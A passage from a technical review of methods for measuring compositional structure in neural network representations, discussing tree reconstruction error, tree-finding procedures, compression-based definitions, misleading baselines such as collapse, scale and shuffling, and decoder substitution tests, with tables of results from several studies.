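The floor could also explain a result that Andreas obtained with coloured digits. He compared the error during training with the mutual information between inputs and representations, roughly how much a representation reveals about the picture that produced it. Both rose at first and later fell together, with a correlation of 0.70 across ten training runs. Andreas considers this consistent with the idea that networks compress their inputs by finding compositional representations. But in this experiment, different pictures of the same concept share a derivation. A network that gradually discards the differences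 between those pictures lowers both the mutual information and the floor, even if its arrangement of the concepts becomes no more additive. Andreas does not report the floor separately, so his result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

An evaluator can remove the floor on the error by averaging all representations with the same derivation before the fit, as Xue and colleagues did with audio clips. The two photographs of a red circle then have an average representation of 1, which a reconstruction of 1 matches exactly. The remaining error measures how far the averages are from an additive pattern.

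Averaging removes all differences between inputs with the same derivation, whether or not they are noise. The average would be the same if the two photographs lay at −99 and 101. If the photographs differ in size and the derivation omits size, averaging hides the omission. Averaging can also give a useless network a low error. If the representations were pure noise around one point, the averages over many photographs would nearly coincide, and the error would approach zero unless the evaluator divided it by the spread of the averages. Reporting the floor as well as the error of the averages avoids some of these problems. With squared distances, the two add up to the total error if each average is weighted by its number of inputs.

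### Searching for the trees

Andreas left open what to do when nobody can supply the derivations. The evaluator would then have to find the trees while fitting the part vectors. Finding the trees is grammar induction, which infers the structure of sentences from unlabelled text. A ten-word sentence has 4,862 possible binary trees, and a twenty-word sentence has almost 1.8 billion.

Grammar induction is still unreliable. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) says that learning representations while searching for trees is unstable. Its method avoids choosing a single tree during training, but the results still depend so much on the random starting point that the paper calls the process a "seed lottery". When the data are ambiguous, good models also choose different valid trees. The search also lowers tree reconstruction error even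 for a network that follows no tree, because the best of 4,862 trees can't fit worse than the one a linguist would supply.

Murty and colleagues, including Andreas, found a way to choose trees without fitting any vectors. If a network built its representation of "red apples are delicious" from the bottom of a tree up, it would finish the vector for "red apples" before combining it with the rest, so that vector could not depend on the rest. They therefore look for the tree whose phrase vectors depend least on the surrounding words.

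1. For each span of consecutive words, add up the vectors that the transformer gives to those words in the full sentence.
2. Calculate the same sum while preventing the words in the span from using information from outside it, starting at a chosen layer.
3. Take the cosine distance between the two sums as the span's dependence on context.
4. Split the sentence where the two resulting spans have the lowest total dependence, and repeat this within each span until only single words remain.
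5. Subtract the total dependence of the chosen tree from that of an average random tree. The mean difference over all sentences is the tree score, and a higher score means that the network is more tree-like.

Suppose that "red apples" has a dependence of 0.1 and "are delicious" has a dependence of 0.2. Splitting after "apples" then gives a total dependence of 0.3. If splitting after "red" gives 0.6 and splitting after "are" gives 0.5, the procedure splits after "apples" because that total is the lowest. Random trees are necessary as a comparison because a network whose representations were unaffected by context would have zero dependence under every tree.

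Murty and colleagues prove that the smallest error of any tree-structured approximation is at most the total dependence of the best tree. Their proof uses a tree-structured network that returns each phrase's context-free vector from step 2. The network can have any number of parameters, so it can be a lookup table with one row per phrase. The total dependence equals the smallest possible error if the context-free vector is the best single substitute for all the vectors a phrase has in different sentences. This assumption held approximately on two of their three datasets.

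The total dependence is then the error floor from the previous subsection, which arises because the same phrase with the same derivation has different vectors in different sentences. A network could therefore have a high tree score even if its vector for "red apples" were unrelated to those for "red pears" and "green apples". The method shows which words a network groups together, while tree reconstruction error tests whether a simple rule predicts the group's vector from its parts.

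In 2022 Murty and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that they trained from scratch. The three tasks were translating computer-generated English sentences into logical formulas (the COGS dataset), carrying out nested operations on lists (M-PCFGSET), and translating questions about US geography into database queries (GeoQuery). Seven of the eight encoders, the parts of the networks that read the input, became more tree-like during training. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the trees also became more similar to the reference trees. On COGS and GeoQuery, the tree score was a better predictor of accuracy on new kinds of combinations than accuracy on familiar combinations was.

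The next table gives the agreement with the reference trees as an F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the procedure | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Always split off the last word | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |
| Always split off the first word | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |

Always splitting off the first word does about as well on COGS and much better on the other two datasets. The comparison also depends on supplied derivations, since Murty and colleagues used the reference trees to choose the layer in step 2 and the stage of training. The aim is to find the network's own trees, which may differ from the reference trees, so low agreement is not necessarily a failure.

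A noise test gives some support to the trees. In six of the eight encoders, a word's vector changed more when Murty and colleagues added noise to another word in the same phrase than when they added it to an equally distant word outside the phrase. With random trees, the two changes were similar. This confirms that the search worked as intended, but the test is only partly independent, because the search selects phrases that depend little on outside words.

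Another way to obtain trees from language models is to connect the tokens of a text by a maximum spanning tree, the tree whose links have the greatest total similarity. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) do this in *StructLens* and find that neighbouring tokens are grouped most strongly in the middle layers. Every set of vectors has such a tree, though, so its existence is not evidence of composition. The tree also links tokens to each other instead of dividing a whole into parts, so it cannot serve directly as a derivation in Andreas's sense.

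### Parts defined by compression

The general version of the compression score that Elmoznino and colleagues proposed in 2024 does not require the evaluator to supply trees or labels. It is based on programs that write each representation as a sequence of symbols, translate the sequences into vectors and then correct the remaining errors. The parts are the symbols used by the shortest such program. An evaluator therefore cannot lower the error by choosing convenient labels, and the definition applies even when nobody knows what the parts are. But the definition assumes that discrete symbols are a suitable description, so a representation that varies smoothly receives a low score.

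These parts belong to the representations and need not correspond to parts of the inputs. For the four switch combinations, the shortest program needs only the third bit, because the representations don't encode *a* on its own. The difference is greater for Korbak and colleagues' random code, in which every message is two random letters. The compression score would treat the letters as the parts and joining them as the rule, so it would rate the code as highly compositional. Tree reconstruction error with colours and shapes as the primitives is high for the same code, because the letters are unrelated to colours or shapes.

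Applying the general definition to a real network would require a search over possible symbols and rules. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest training a network to compress representations into symbols and then reconstruct the representations from them, but they did not try this. They expect the result to depend on the architecture, training settings and amount of data. An evaluator would have to choose a compression network instead of derivations.

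In October 2026, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, offered a definition based on structure that appears only when the parts are modelled together. Their main illustration is a computer program. Suppose two files contain the same long block of code, once each. Turning the block into a reusable function saves nothing in either file alone, but it shortens the two files together. The best library of functions for the whole then contains something that neither of the separate libraries had. In general, the amount of new structure is

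C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

where x is the whole and x_a and x_b are its parts. The letter m stands for the "library" of each, meaning the regularities in its shortest description without the random details. K is again the length of the shortest program, here one that produces the library of the whole from those of the parts. The score is close to zero if both files already use the same library, and also if they have nothing in common. The definition can therefore distinguish new structure from repetition without a composition function or any interpretation of the parts.

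The measure still requires the object to be divided into parts. For larger objects, the evaluator chooses a tree and calculates a score at every join. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues conjecture that the natural tree is the one with the highest total score. To support this, they prove that each branch of such a tree is also the highest-scoring tree for its own part, and that joining three parts at once never gives a higher total than joining them in two steps. The lowest total would not work as a criterion, because a tree that joins all the symbols in one step achieves it for any object. They do not settle whether a wrong tree can make an object look compositional when it is not.

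To test the definition, they evolved strings of 128 symbols, selecting for new structure at every scale, and obtained patterns nested within patterns. When they selected for the total amount of structure instead, the repeats were longer and less hierarchical. Images evolved for new structure also looked more unified than images evolved for total structure. In both experiments they fixed the tree in advance, repeatedly dividing strings into halves and images into quarters. They did not apply the definition to a network's representations. That would also require choosing how parts combine, because the definition assumes that the whole is its parts placed end to end, and a network's vector for a blue circle is generally not a vector for blue followed by a vector for circle.

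## Low error without compositional structure, and the baselines that expose it

A flexible composition function is one cause of a misleadingly low error. Even with sensible derivations and plain addition, the error can also be misleadingly low because of how the network's vectors are distributed or because the dataset has few combinations.

### Collapse

If a network gives every input the same vector, its tree reconstruction error is zero. Suppose it maps all four combinations of two colours and two shapes to (5, 5). If we assign (5, 5) to both colours and (0, 0) to both shapes, adding the colour and shape vectors always gives exactly (5, 5). Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022) object in *COAT* that Andreas's measure can therefore give a collapsed network a good score.

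The same problem arises when the vectors are nearly identical. Suppose a network represents the red circle and the blue square as 5.01, and the red square and the blue circle as 5.00. The lowest average error under addition is 0.005, which looks like a good fit. But the small differences between the objects follow the exclusive-or pattern, so addition explains none of them. The evaluator can detect this by dividing the squared error by the total variation of the representations around their mean, which gives 100 percent in this example.

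Andreas's own training curves, from his experiment with visual concepts, begin close to collapse. He used Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that vary in digit, digit colour, background colour and stroke, and trained on 9,000 examples. To represent a concept, the network turns the two example pictures into vectors, adds them, multiplies the sum by a matrix and squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh. It then multiplies this representation by the third picture's vector to decide whether that picture fits the concept. After training, it was right on 75.2 percent of 500 validation examples, averaged over ten runs. (Two pictures often fit more than one concept, so a perfect score is impossible.)

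The error started low, then rose and fell. Andreas attributes the low initial values to representations that still barely distinguish between inputs. An evaluator who looked only at the error could therefore mistake an untrained network for a compositional one.

The correlation between the error and the mutual information was 0.70 over all of training and 0.71 from the peak of the mutual information onwards. Collapse can account for part of the first correlation, because a collapsed network has zero error and zero mutual information. The second correlation leaves out the initial rise, but it could come from the network discarding differences between pictures of the same concept, as the previous section explained.

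Mutual information is also hard to measure in such a network. If 500 examples have 500 different vectors, each vector identifies its example, so the true mutual information is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, however the vectors are arranged. The method Andreas used divides the range of each number in a vector into bins and treats vectors as equal if they fall into the same bins. Its estimate therefore depends on how closely the vectors cluster. If training pushes many numbers towards −1 or 1, the ends of tanh's range, more vectors share bins and the estimate falls, even if the network has found no useful structure. Andreas refers readers to a 2018 paper by Andrew Saxe and colleagues on the limits of the method.

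Partial collapse is harder to detect. If a network encodes colour and ignores shape, an additive model reconstructs its representations with zero error by using the same vector for every shape, and colour explains all of their variation. The representations are additive but contain no information about shape. To notice this, the evaluator has to check the main effect of each factor separately.

### Scale

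Shrinking a network's representation vectors reduces the Euclidean error, even if an engineer increases the next layer's weights to keep the network's behavior exactly the same. The raw errors of two networks are therefore comparable only if their representations have the same scale.

Wu and Goodman (2019), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning*, used raw errors to test whether captions help a model learn more compositional representations of images. The images show geometric shapes in various colours, sizes and positions. Two models, VAE and GAN+ALI, learned from the images alone, while VAEVAE and VAEGAN also learned from captions. All four produce a representation from the image alone. To reconstruct that representation, Wu and Goodman fitted a vector for every colour, shape, size and coordinate, combined these into a vector for each object, and averaged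 the object vectors.

The table shows the errors when the rule that builds an object is a linear function and when it is a three-layer neural network. L2 is straight-line distance, and L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers.

| Model | Captions in training | Linear, L2 | Linear, L1 | Three layers, L2 | Three layers, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | no | 4.47 | 21.49 | 2.61 | 12.69 |
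| GAN+ALI | no | 4.61 | 19.51 | 2.24 | 10.54 |
| VAEVAE | yes | 3.69 | 16.19 | 1.84 | 8.74 |
| VAEGAN | yes | 2.05 | 10.39 | 1.62 | 8.21 |

The models trained with captions have lower errors in every column, and Wu and Goodman conclude that these models' representations reflect the objects better. But they report neither the lengths of the vectors nor a shuffled baseline. VAEGAN's first error is 46 percent of VAE's, and we would see the same ratio if the two were equally compositional and VAEGAN's vectors were spread out 46 percent as widely. The agreement between columns does not rule this out, because a smaller scale lowers every column. But scale cannot explain the whole difference, because it would give the same ratio everywhere, and with three layers the L2 ratio is 62 percent.

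VAE and GAN+ALI swap ranks between the first two columns. This can happen because L1 penalises many small misses more heavily than L2 does. A miss of 2 in one number counts as 2 under both distances, but a miss of 0.75 in each of four numbers counts as 1.5 under L2 and 3 under L1. Without a reason to prefer one distance, the evaluator cannot say which of these two models is closer to additive.

A VAE's training pulls its representations towards a standard bell curve, but this does not guarantee a common scale. Wu and Goodman represent each picture by the mean of the distribution that the model assigns to it. If the model does not use one of the numbers in the representation, the mean for that number is close to zero for every picture. A model that uses fewer numbers therefore tends to have less variation and a lower error. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality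 in Zero-Shot Learning*, consider VAE representations inherently easier to decompose, so they divide the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes.

Raw errors are safer for comparing two sets of derivations on the same representations, because the scale is the same. Two models can differ in scale, so the evaluator can divide each model's error by the spread of its vectors around their mean. Dividing by the vectors' average length is not enough, because if they all share a large component, almost any error is small compared with their length.

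### Too few combinations

An additive fit can explain much of the variation in completely random vectors if the dataset is small. Suppose an evaluator draws an independent random vector for each combination of *a* colours and *b* shapes. The variation around the mean has ab − 1 degrees of freedom, meaning quantities that can vary independently. The colour effects use a − 1 of these and the shape effects b − 1, which leaves

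(ab − 1) − (a − 1) − (b − 1) = (a − 1)(b − 1)

for the interaction. In random data, each degree of freedom receives the same amount of variation on average. The expected share that a least-squares additive fit leaves unexplained is therefore

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (ab − 1).

| Colours × shapes | Expected share left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 33% |
| 3 × 3 | 50% |
| 5 × 5 | 67% |
| 10 × 10 | 82% |
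| 25 × 25 | 92% |

With 625 objects, an unexplained share of one third would be strong evidence of additive structure, but with four objects, chance alone produces the same share.

The formula also gives the average result of shuffling any real representations among the combinations, provided that they are not all identical. The network from the earlier sections places a red circle at (0, 0), a red square at (0, 2), a blue circle at (2, 0) and a blue square at (2, 6). Interaction accounts for 4 of the 28 units of squared variation, or 14 percent, compared with an average of 33 percent under shuffling. There are only three essentially different ways to arrange four vectors in a two-by-two grid, because swapping the two colours, the two shapes, or the roles of colour and shape does not change the error. The three arrangements leave 4, 8 and 16 units unexplained, which average to a third of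 28. The true arrangement is the best of the three, which would happen by luck one time in three, and a shuffling test on a two-by-two grid can never give stronger evidence than this. The test becomes useful with three colours and three shapes, which allow 5,040 arrangements.

Testing on held-out combinations removes the advantage of a small grid. If the evaluator fits three of the four objects and predicts the fourth, the error is 4 whichever object is left out, compared with 1 when least squares fits all four. For a full grid, leaving out one combination at a time multiplies each least-squares error by

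ab / ((a − 1)(b − 1)),

which is 4 for a two-by-two grid and about 1.09 for 25 colours and 25 shapes. With random vectors, the additive prediction of a held-out item is on average worse than simply predicting the mean of the other items. Shuffled audio data show this clearly. When Xue and colleagues shuffled the sound labels for CLAP, a model trained on recordings paired with text, even the best of 100 shuffles had a relative error of 1.015 on held-out combinations. A prediction of all zeros would have scored 1.

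### Crowded vectors and shuffled derivations

Cosine distance avoids the problem of scale but not the problem of crowding, which Liu and Neubig found in their language models. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although they differ in their second and third components. The similarity comes from the large first component, which carries no information because all the vectors share it.

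Xue and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.968 between predicted and actual vectors for the speech model HuBERT, and 0.686 for CLAP. After shuffling the labels, the best similarities were 0.957 for HuBERT and 0.270 for CLAP. The correct labels therefore barely help predict HuBERT's vectors but help a lot with CLAP's.

To obtain a shuffled baseline, the evaluator randomly reassigns the derivations to the inputs, refits the part vectors and repeats this many times. Shuffling changes only which derivation is paired with which representation, so scale, crowding, complete collapse and a small number of combinations affect the true and the shuffled error alike. If several pictures show a red circle, they should all receive the same new derivation. Otherwise shuffling also breaks up groups of similar vectors, and even a network with an arbitrary vector for each combination will beat the baseline.

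Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used both held-out combinations of concepts and shuffling. Their main data were 2,458 sentences from dialogues with virtual assistants, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request to find an adventure film at a certain cinema has the labels "location", "theatre name" and "genre". As in the later audio study, they averaged the vectors of all inputs with the same labels. This gave 90 averages, and they predicted each one from concept vectors fitted to the other 89. They repeated the procedure 100 times with the concept sets shuffled.

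Holding out combinations matters here because 47 concept vectors could explain about half the variation in 90 random vectors. Besides cosine similarity, Guo and colleagues report how often the true average is among the five nearest to the prediction. The fifth column of the table shows the advantage over shuffling divided by the largest possible advantage, which is 1 minus the shuffled similarity.

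| Model | True labels | Shuffled labels | Advantage | Share of possible advantage | Among nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 0.56 | 59% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.281 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.120 | 0.65 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, the true average was among the nearest five only 4 to 5 percent of the time. All three models clearly beat shuffling, so sums of concept vectors predict combinations that were absent from the fit. The ranking of the models is less clear, because Llama 2 has the highest raw similarity and the highest share of the possible advantage, but the smallest advantage and the lowest retrieval rate. Its advantage is small partly because of crowding, since a shuffled similarity of 0.815 leaves a possible gain of at most 0.185.

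Guo and colleagues also followed BERT through training, using the vector of the marker at the start of each sentence.

| Training steps | Squared error | True labels | Shuffled labels | Advantage | Share of possible advantage | Among nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 0.107 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 40,000 | 62.5 | 0.8773 | 0.7724 | 0.105 | 0.46 | 48% |
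| 100,000 | 47.2 | 0.9201 | 0.8323 | 0.088 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 21.2 | 0.9545 | 0.9149 | 0.040 | 0.47 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 21.1 | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 0.044 | 0.49 | 48% |

Before any training, BERT has the highest cosine similarity in the table but almost no advantage over shuffling. Its squared error is also lower than at 100,000 steps. The error in Andreas's experiment was similarly low at first.

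Guo and colleagues say that compositionality increases steadily as training continues. The squared error supports this after 20,000 steps, when it falls by two thirds. Over the same period, the advantage over shuffling shrinks from 0.107 to 0.044 but stays close to half of the possible advantage. The shrinkage therefore reflects renewed crowding more than a loss of structure, and the falling error is not good evidence that compositionality increased. The cosine figures support a large increase in the first 20,000 steps and no clear trend afterwards.

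The choice of metric also affects whether compositionality appears to rise or fall across the layers of SBERT. Guo and colleagues report an abrupt drop at the last layer, where the similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled similarity falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage over shuffling rises from 0.11 to 0.29. As a share of the largest possible advantage, however, it falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

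### Dependence on the parts without addition

A network that beats the shuffled baseline has representations that depend on the parts, but they need not be additive. Suppose a network numbers five colours from 1 to 5, does the same for five shapes, and represents each object by the product of its colour and shape numbers. An additive fit to these products leaves only 10 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with an average of 67 percent after shuffling.

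A stronger baseline uses the labels without an additive model. Xue and colleagues predicted the vector for each held-out combination of sounds by copying the vector of the combination with the most similar labels, or by averaging the others with more weight on those that share more labels. They held out about a fifth of the combinations in 20 random splits. On the FSD50K recordings, the additive fit for CLAP had a relative error of 0.78, just below the label-overlap baseline's 0.81. For HuBERT, the additive fit had an error of 0.42, about the same as with shuffled labels (0.43) and well above the label-overlap baseline's 0.25. CLAP therefore has some additive structure beyond the tendency of similar scenes to have similar vectors, though the margin is small.

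### Structure already present in the inputs

Compositional structure in a representation may come from the inputs and not from anything the network has learned. Xie and colleagues designed their Compositional Object Algebra Test (COAT) with this concern in mind. Each test has four computer-generated scenes. Adding some objects, such as two blue cubes, to scene A gives scene B, and adding the same objects to scene C gives scene D. In an additive representation,

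B − A + C = D,

where each letter stands for the scene's vector. The test needs no fitted part vectors, because the objects that the scenes share cancel out.

Raw pixels nearly pass. If the objects do not overlap in the picture, subtracting A from B leaves little more than the pixels of the new cubes, and adding these to C gives almost exactly D. Xie and colleagues therefore selected 1,600 tests with strong occlusion, where objects hide parts of each other and pixel arithmetic produces a visibly wrong picture. They scored each representation by

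COAT = 1 − (error for D) / (average error for a random scene),

which corrects for scale and crowding. Raw pixels scored 97 percent without occlusion and still 75 percent with it.

A network must also pass tests with "hard negatives", altered versions of D. One lacks an object, another has an object of the wrong colour, and a third is the result of pixel arithmetic. The prediction B − A + C must be closer to the true D than to the altered scene significantly more often than half the time. A network that doesn't encode colour would fail, so these tests can detect partial collapse.

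Xie and colleagues computed tree reconstruction error for comparison, using a transformer as the composition function. The most instructive case is slot attention, a model that represents a scene as a set of "slots", ideally one for each object.

| Representation | Hard negatives | COAT score | Tree reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | not applicable | 75% | not reported |
| Plain autoencoder | fail | none | 10.3 |
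| Variational autoencoders, three settings | fail | none | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Slot attention | pass | 49% | 5.8 |
| Slot attention, duplicate slots removed | pass | 61% | 4.7 |
| Slot attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | pass | 77% | 2.4 |

The variational autoencoders fail the hard-negative tests and unmodified slot attention passes them, yet the autoencoders have less than half its tree reconstruction error. The errors are raw distances, so scale, lost information and the flexible composition function could all contribute to this gap. Slot attention outperforms the pixel baseline only after the clean-up, and by less than two points.

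The problem is even more obvious in audio, because sounds add together physically. *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations* (Chen, Steers and colleagues, 2026) adapted COAT to artificial mixtures of up to four sound sources, with 1 as a perfect score. A recording reduced to 768 numbers by simple downsampling scored 1.00, while the best of seven trained networks scored 0.41. A high score on such a test would therefore not show that a network had learned to separate the sources.

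Text can contain structure of this kind too. Requests that mention the same concepts tend to use the same words, and an untrained network turns similar texts into slightly similar vectors. This probably explains why, with untrained BERT, the right average was among the nearest five 44 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent after shuffling. Crowding does not hide the effect, since retrieval depends only on which vectors are closest. After a million training steps, the rate was again 44 percent. SBERT's layer 0, normally the word vectors before the first transformer layer, and its final layer both had a retrieval rate of 59 percent. By this measure, neither model's training contributed much to the additive structure. Because the structure is real, shuffling would not reveal where it came from, so the useful baselines here are raw inputs, word vectors and untrained networks.

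### High error despite compositional structure

The downsampled recordings scored 1.00 on Chen and colleagues' version of COAT but only 0.23 on their version of tree reconstruction error. For the second test, they fitted vectors for timbre, pitch, repetition rate and loudness, combined them with a small transformer, and measured the cosine similarity to the actual vector on held-out scenes, so higher scores are better. The recording of a mixture is the sum of the recordings of its sources, but the waveform of a high flute note is not the sum of a vector for "high" and a vector for "flute". The representation is therefore compositional down to the level of whole sources, while the derivations also break each source into its attributes.

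All seven trained networks scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on this second test. Random vectors scored 0.00, but they point in all directions, so they don't control for crowding. Without a shuffled baseline, it is unclear how much of the high scores comes from compositional structure.

A network can also have the right structure in an inconvenient format, which adds to its error. Slot attention often gives one object two slots, and its unused slots contain leftover content that differs from scene to scene. Removing the duplicate slots and the leftover content, without changing the network, raised its COAT score from 49 to 77 percent and lowered its tree reconstruction error from 5.8 to 2.4. However, this clean-up uses information from the decoder, so a later component that receives only the slots could not easily repeat it.

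The audio study by Xue and colleagues may have had a similar problem on FSD50K, where the source vectors were fitted without a constant. HuBERT's vectors share a large common component, and a sum of source vectors can overcount it, as in the wavelet experiment. This may account for some of HuBERT's error. Label overlap avoids the problem by copying or averaging whole representations. On the second dataset, CHiME-Home, Xue and colleagues subtracted the mean before fitting, and label overlap no longer had the lower relative error (0.14, compared with 0.13 for the additive fit). Shuffled labels also gave 0.13, so this is not evidence that HuBERT is additive.

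A representation can have some compositional structure even when the fit is poor. Guo and colleagues split 278 words into roots and suffixes, such as "weightily" into "weight", "y" and "ly", and predicted each word's vector in word2vec, an early model of word meaning, from the other words. The average cosine similarity was only 0.44, but this was higher than in any of the 100 shuffles. Roots and suffixes therefore help to predict a word's vector, though they leave much of it unexplained. The similarity of 0.9884 for untrained BERT is much higher, but it isn't evidence that the concepts help with prediction.

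## Whether the network uses the structure that the error finds

If a network's tree reconstruction error is low and well below the shuffled baseline, its representations can be closely approximated by combining representations of the inputs' parts. Andreas proves that this constrains the distances between representations, but a low error doesn't show whether later layers use the structure. Researchers have to intervene in the network to find that out.

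### Similar derivations, similar representations

Andreas's Proposition 1 limits how far apart two representations can be if their derivations are similar. If no item-level error is greater than ε, then

δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(D(x), D(x′)) + 2ε.

Here Δ is the tree edit distance, the cost of turning one derivation into the other. Replacing a primitive costs 1, and deleting a branch costs as much as the branch has primitives. A red circle and a red square are therefore 1 apart, a red circle and a blue square are 2 apart, and "blue" is 1 away from "blue circle". (The printed definition has an indicator the wrong way round, so that a blue circle would be 2 away from itself and 0 away from a red square. The proof uses the correct version.)

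The proposition has three conditions.

1. The vectors of any two primitives are at most 1 apart.
2. The vector of each primitive is at most 1 away from the identity element of the composition function, which changes nothing when composed with another vector. For addition, this is the zero vector.
3. Composition does not amplify distances: δ(a * b, c * d) ≤ δ(a, c) + δ(b, d).

When composition is addition and distance is Euclidean, the first two conditions only set the unit of length. The evaluator can meet them by shrinking all the vectors, which also shrinks ε. The third condition then holds automatically.

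The proof first bounds the distance between the two reconstructions. Identical primitives have the same vector, and different ones are at most 1 apart. By the third condition, the distance at the top of the tree is at most the sum of these distances. If the smallest edit deletes a branch, the proof replaces the branch with the identity element. A branch with three primitives, for example, is at most 3 away from that element. The reconstructions are therefore no further apart than the edit distance. Since f(x) and f(x′) are each within ε of their own reconstructions, the distance between them is at most the edit distance plus 2ε.

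This last argument uses the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Andreas does not list it among his requirements for δ, and cosine distance does not satisfy it. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1, but the detour through (1, 1) is 0.59 long. The proposition therefore does not cover his experiments with visual concepts and phrases. It does not cover his experiment with messages either, because linear composition has no identity element unless both of its matrices are the identity matrix.

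The bound also depends on the largest item-level error, not the average. If 99 objects fit perfectly and one has an error of 10, the average error is 0.1, but that object can be 10 further from the others than their derivations imply.

The converse of the proposition fails, because inputs with different derivations can have the same representation. Suppose a network represents each sum by its result. Then 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 are both represented by 4, and addition rebuilds both exactly, although their derivations are 2 apart. Similarly, 1 + 9 and 9 + 1 have the same representation, while the representations of 1 + 1 and 1 + 9 are 8 apart even though the sums share a number. Zero error therefore does not guarantee high topographic similarity, which requires distances between representations to correlate with distances between derivations.

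A code can satisfy the bound without being additive. In the exclusive-or code, two inputs have representations 1 apart if they differ in one switch and the same representation if they differ in both. No distance between representations exceeds the edit distance, but the average error under addition is 0.5.

### A good fit to something the network ignores

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by three numbers. The first is 0 for red and 10 for blue, and the second is 0 for circles and 10 for squares. The third is 0.01 for red squares and blue circles, and 0 for the other two objects. The best additive description has an average error of 0.005 and accounts for more than 99.9999 percent of the variation. But if the next layer discards the first two numbers and multiplies the third by 100, its output is the exclusive-or of colour and shape, which depends entirely on the residual that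 the additive description leaves out.

Real networks can have both problems. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier cases in which a model failed at a task even though a classifier could extract the necessary information from its representations. As for small residuals, the sparse autoencoders that Ma and colleagues studied never reconstruct a language model's internal vector perfectly. Ma and colleagues left the missing part in place during their experiments, citing evidence that it can affect behaviour.

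### Feeding the reconstruction to the decoder

An evaluator can replace each representation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the network on that. In the example with three numbers, a least-squares reconstruction sets the third number to 0.005 for every object. The output is then always 0.5, so the failure is obvious despite the low error.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) applied this substitution test to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder turned a sequence of up to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder had to reproduce the digits from that vector.

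To reconstruct the vector, they fitted one vector for each digit and one for each role, meaning the digit's place in the sequence. For the sequence 5, 2, 4 the reconstruction is

M(5 ⊗ first + 2 ⊗ second + 4 ⊗ third),

where each word or digit stands for its vector. The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and the fitted matrix M turns the result into 60 numbers. With ten digits, six positions and 20 numbers per vector, M can in effect give "5 in first place" any vector at all. The fit is then the same as additive composition with a separate primitive for each digit in each position, except that it minimises squared distances.

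The choice of roles corresponds to the choice of derivations, and McCoy and colleagues compared six options. A digit's role can be its position counted from the left, from the right or from both ends, its two neighbouring digits, or its place in a tree. In the sixth option, all digits have the same role, so the reconstruction ignores order. After fitting, they gave the reconstructions to the original decoder without further training. The table shows the output's accuracy, averaged over five networks.

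| Network and task | From left | From right | Both ends | Neighbours | Tree | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-directional, copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| One-directional, reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| One-directional, sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tree-shaped, copy | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Two-directional, copy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

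The roles that work are mostly the ones the task calls for. Positions counted from the left work better for copying, and positions counted from the right work better for reversal. Sorting the digits by size does not require their original order, and a reconstruction that ignores order does almost as well as any other on that task. None of the roles tried works for the two-directional network, which was also the least accurate with its own vectors (83 percent, compared with about 99 percent or more for the others). It may use a role that McCoy and colleagues did not try, or it may have no robust way of representing order.

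In experiments that paired different encoders and decoders, the decoder largely determined which roles fitted the vectors. With a one-directional encoder and a tree-shaped decoder, tree positions gave an accuracy of 0.88, while positions from the left gave only 0.05. One would expect this if training adapts the vectors to the decoder.

Nobody knows how small a reconstruction error has to be before it stops mattering, and substitution also helps with this problem. For SPINN, a sentence encoder from 2016, the squared reconstruction error divided by the error for random vectors was 0.18 with tree positions and 0.25 without word order. McCoy and colleagues then trained classifiers on SPINN's own vectors and fed them the reconstructions. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier kept its original answer in 76 percent of cases with tree positions and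 58 percent without word order. On the other tasks, such as rating the sentiment of film reviews, average agreement was 76 percent with tree positions and 74 percent without word order. The same difference in error therefore mattered for the first task but, on average, hardly affected the others.

### Substitution in large language models

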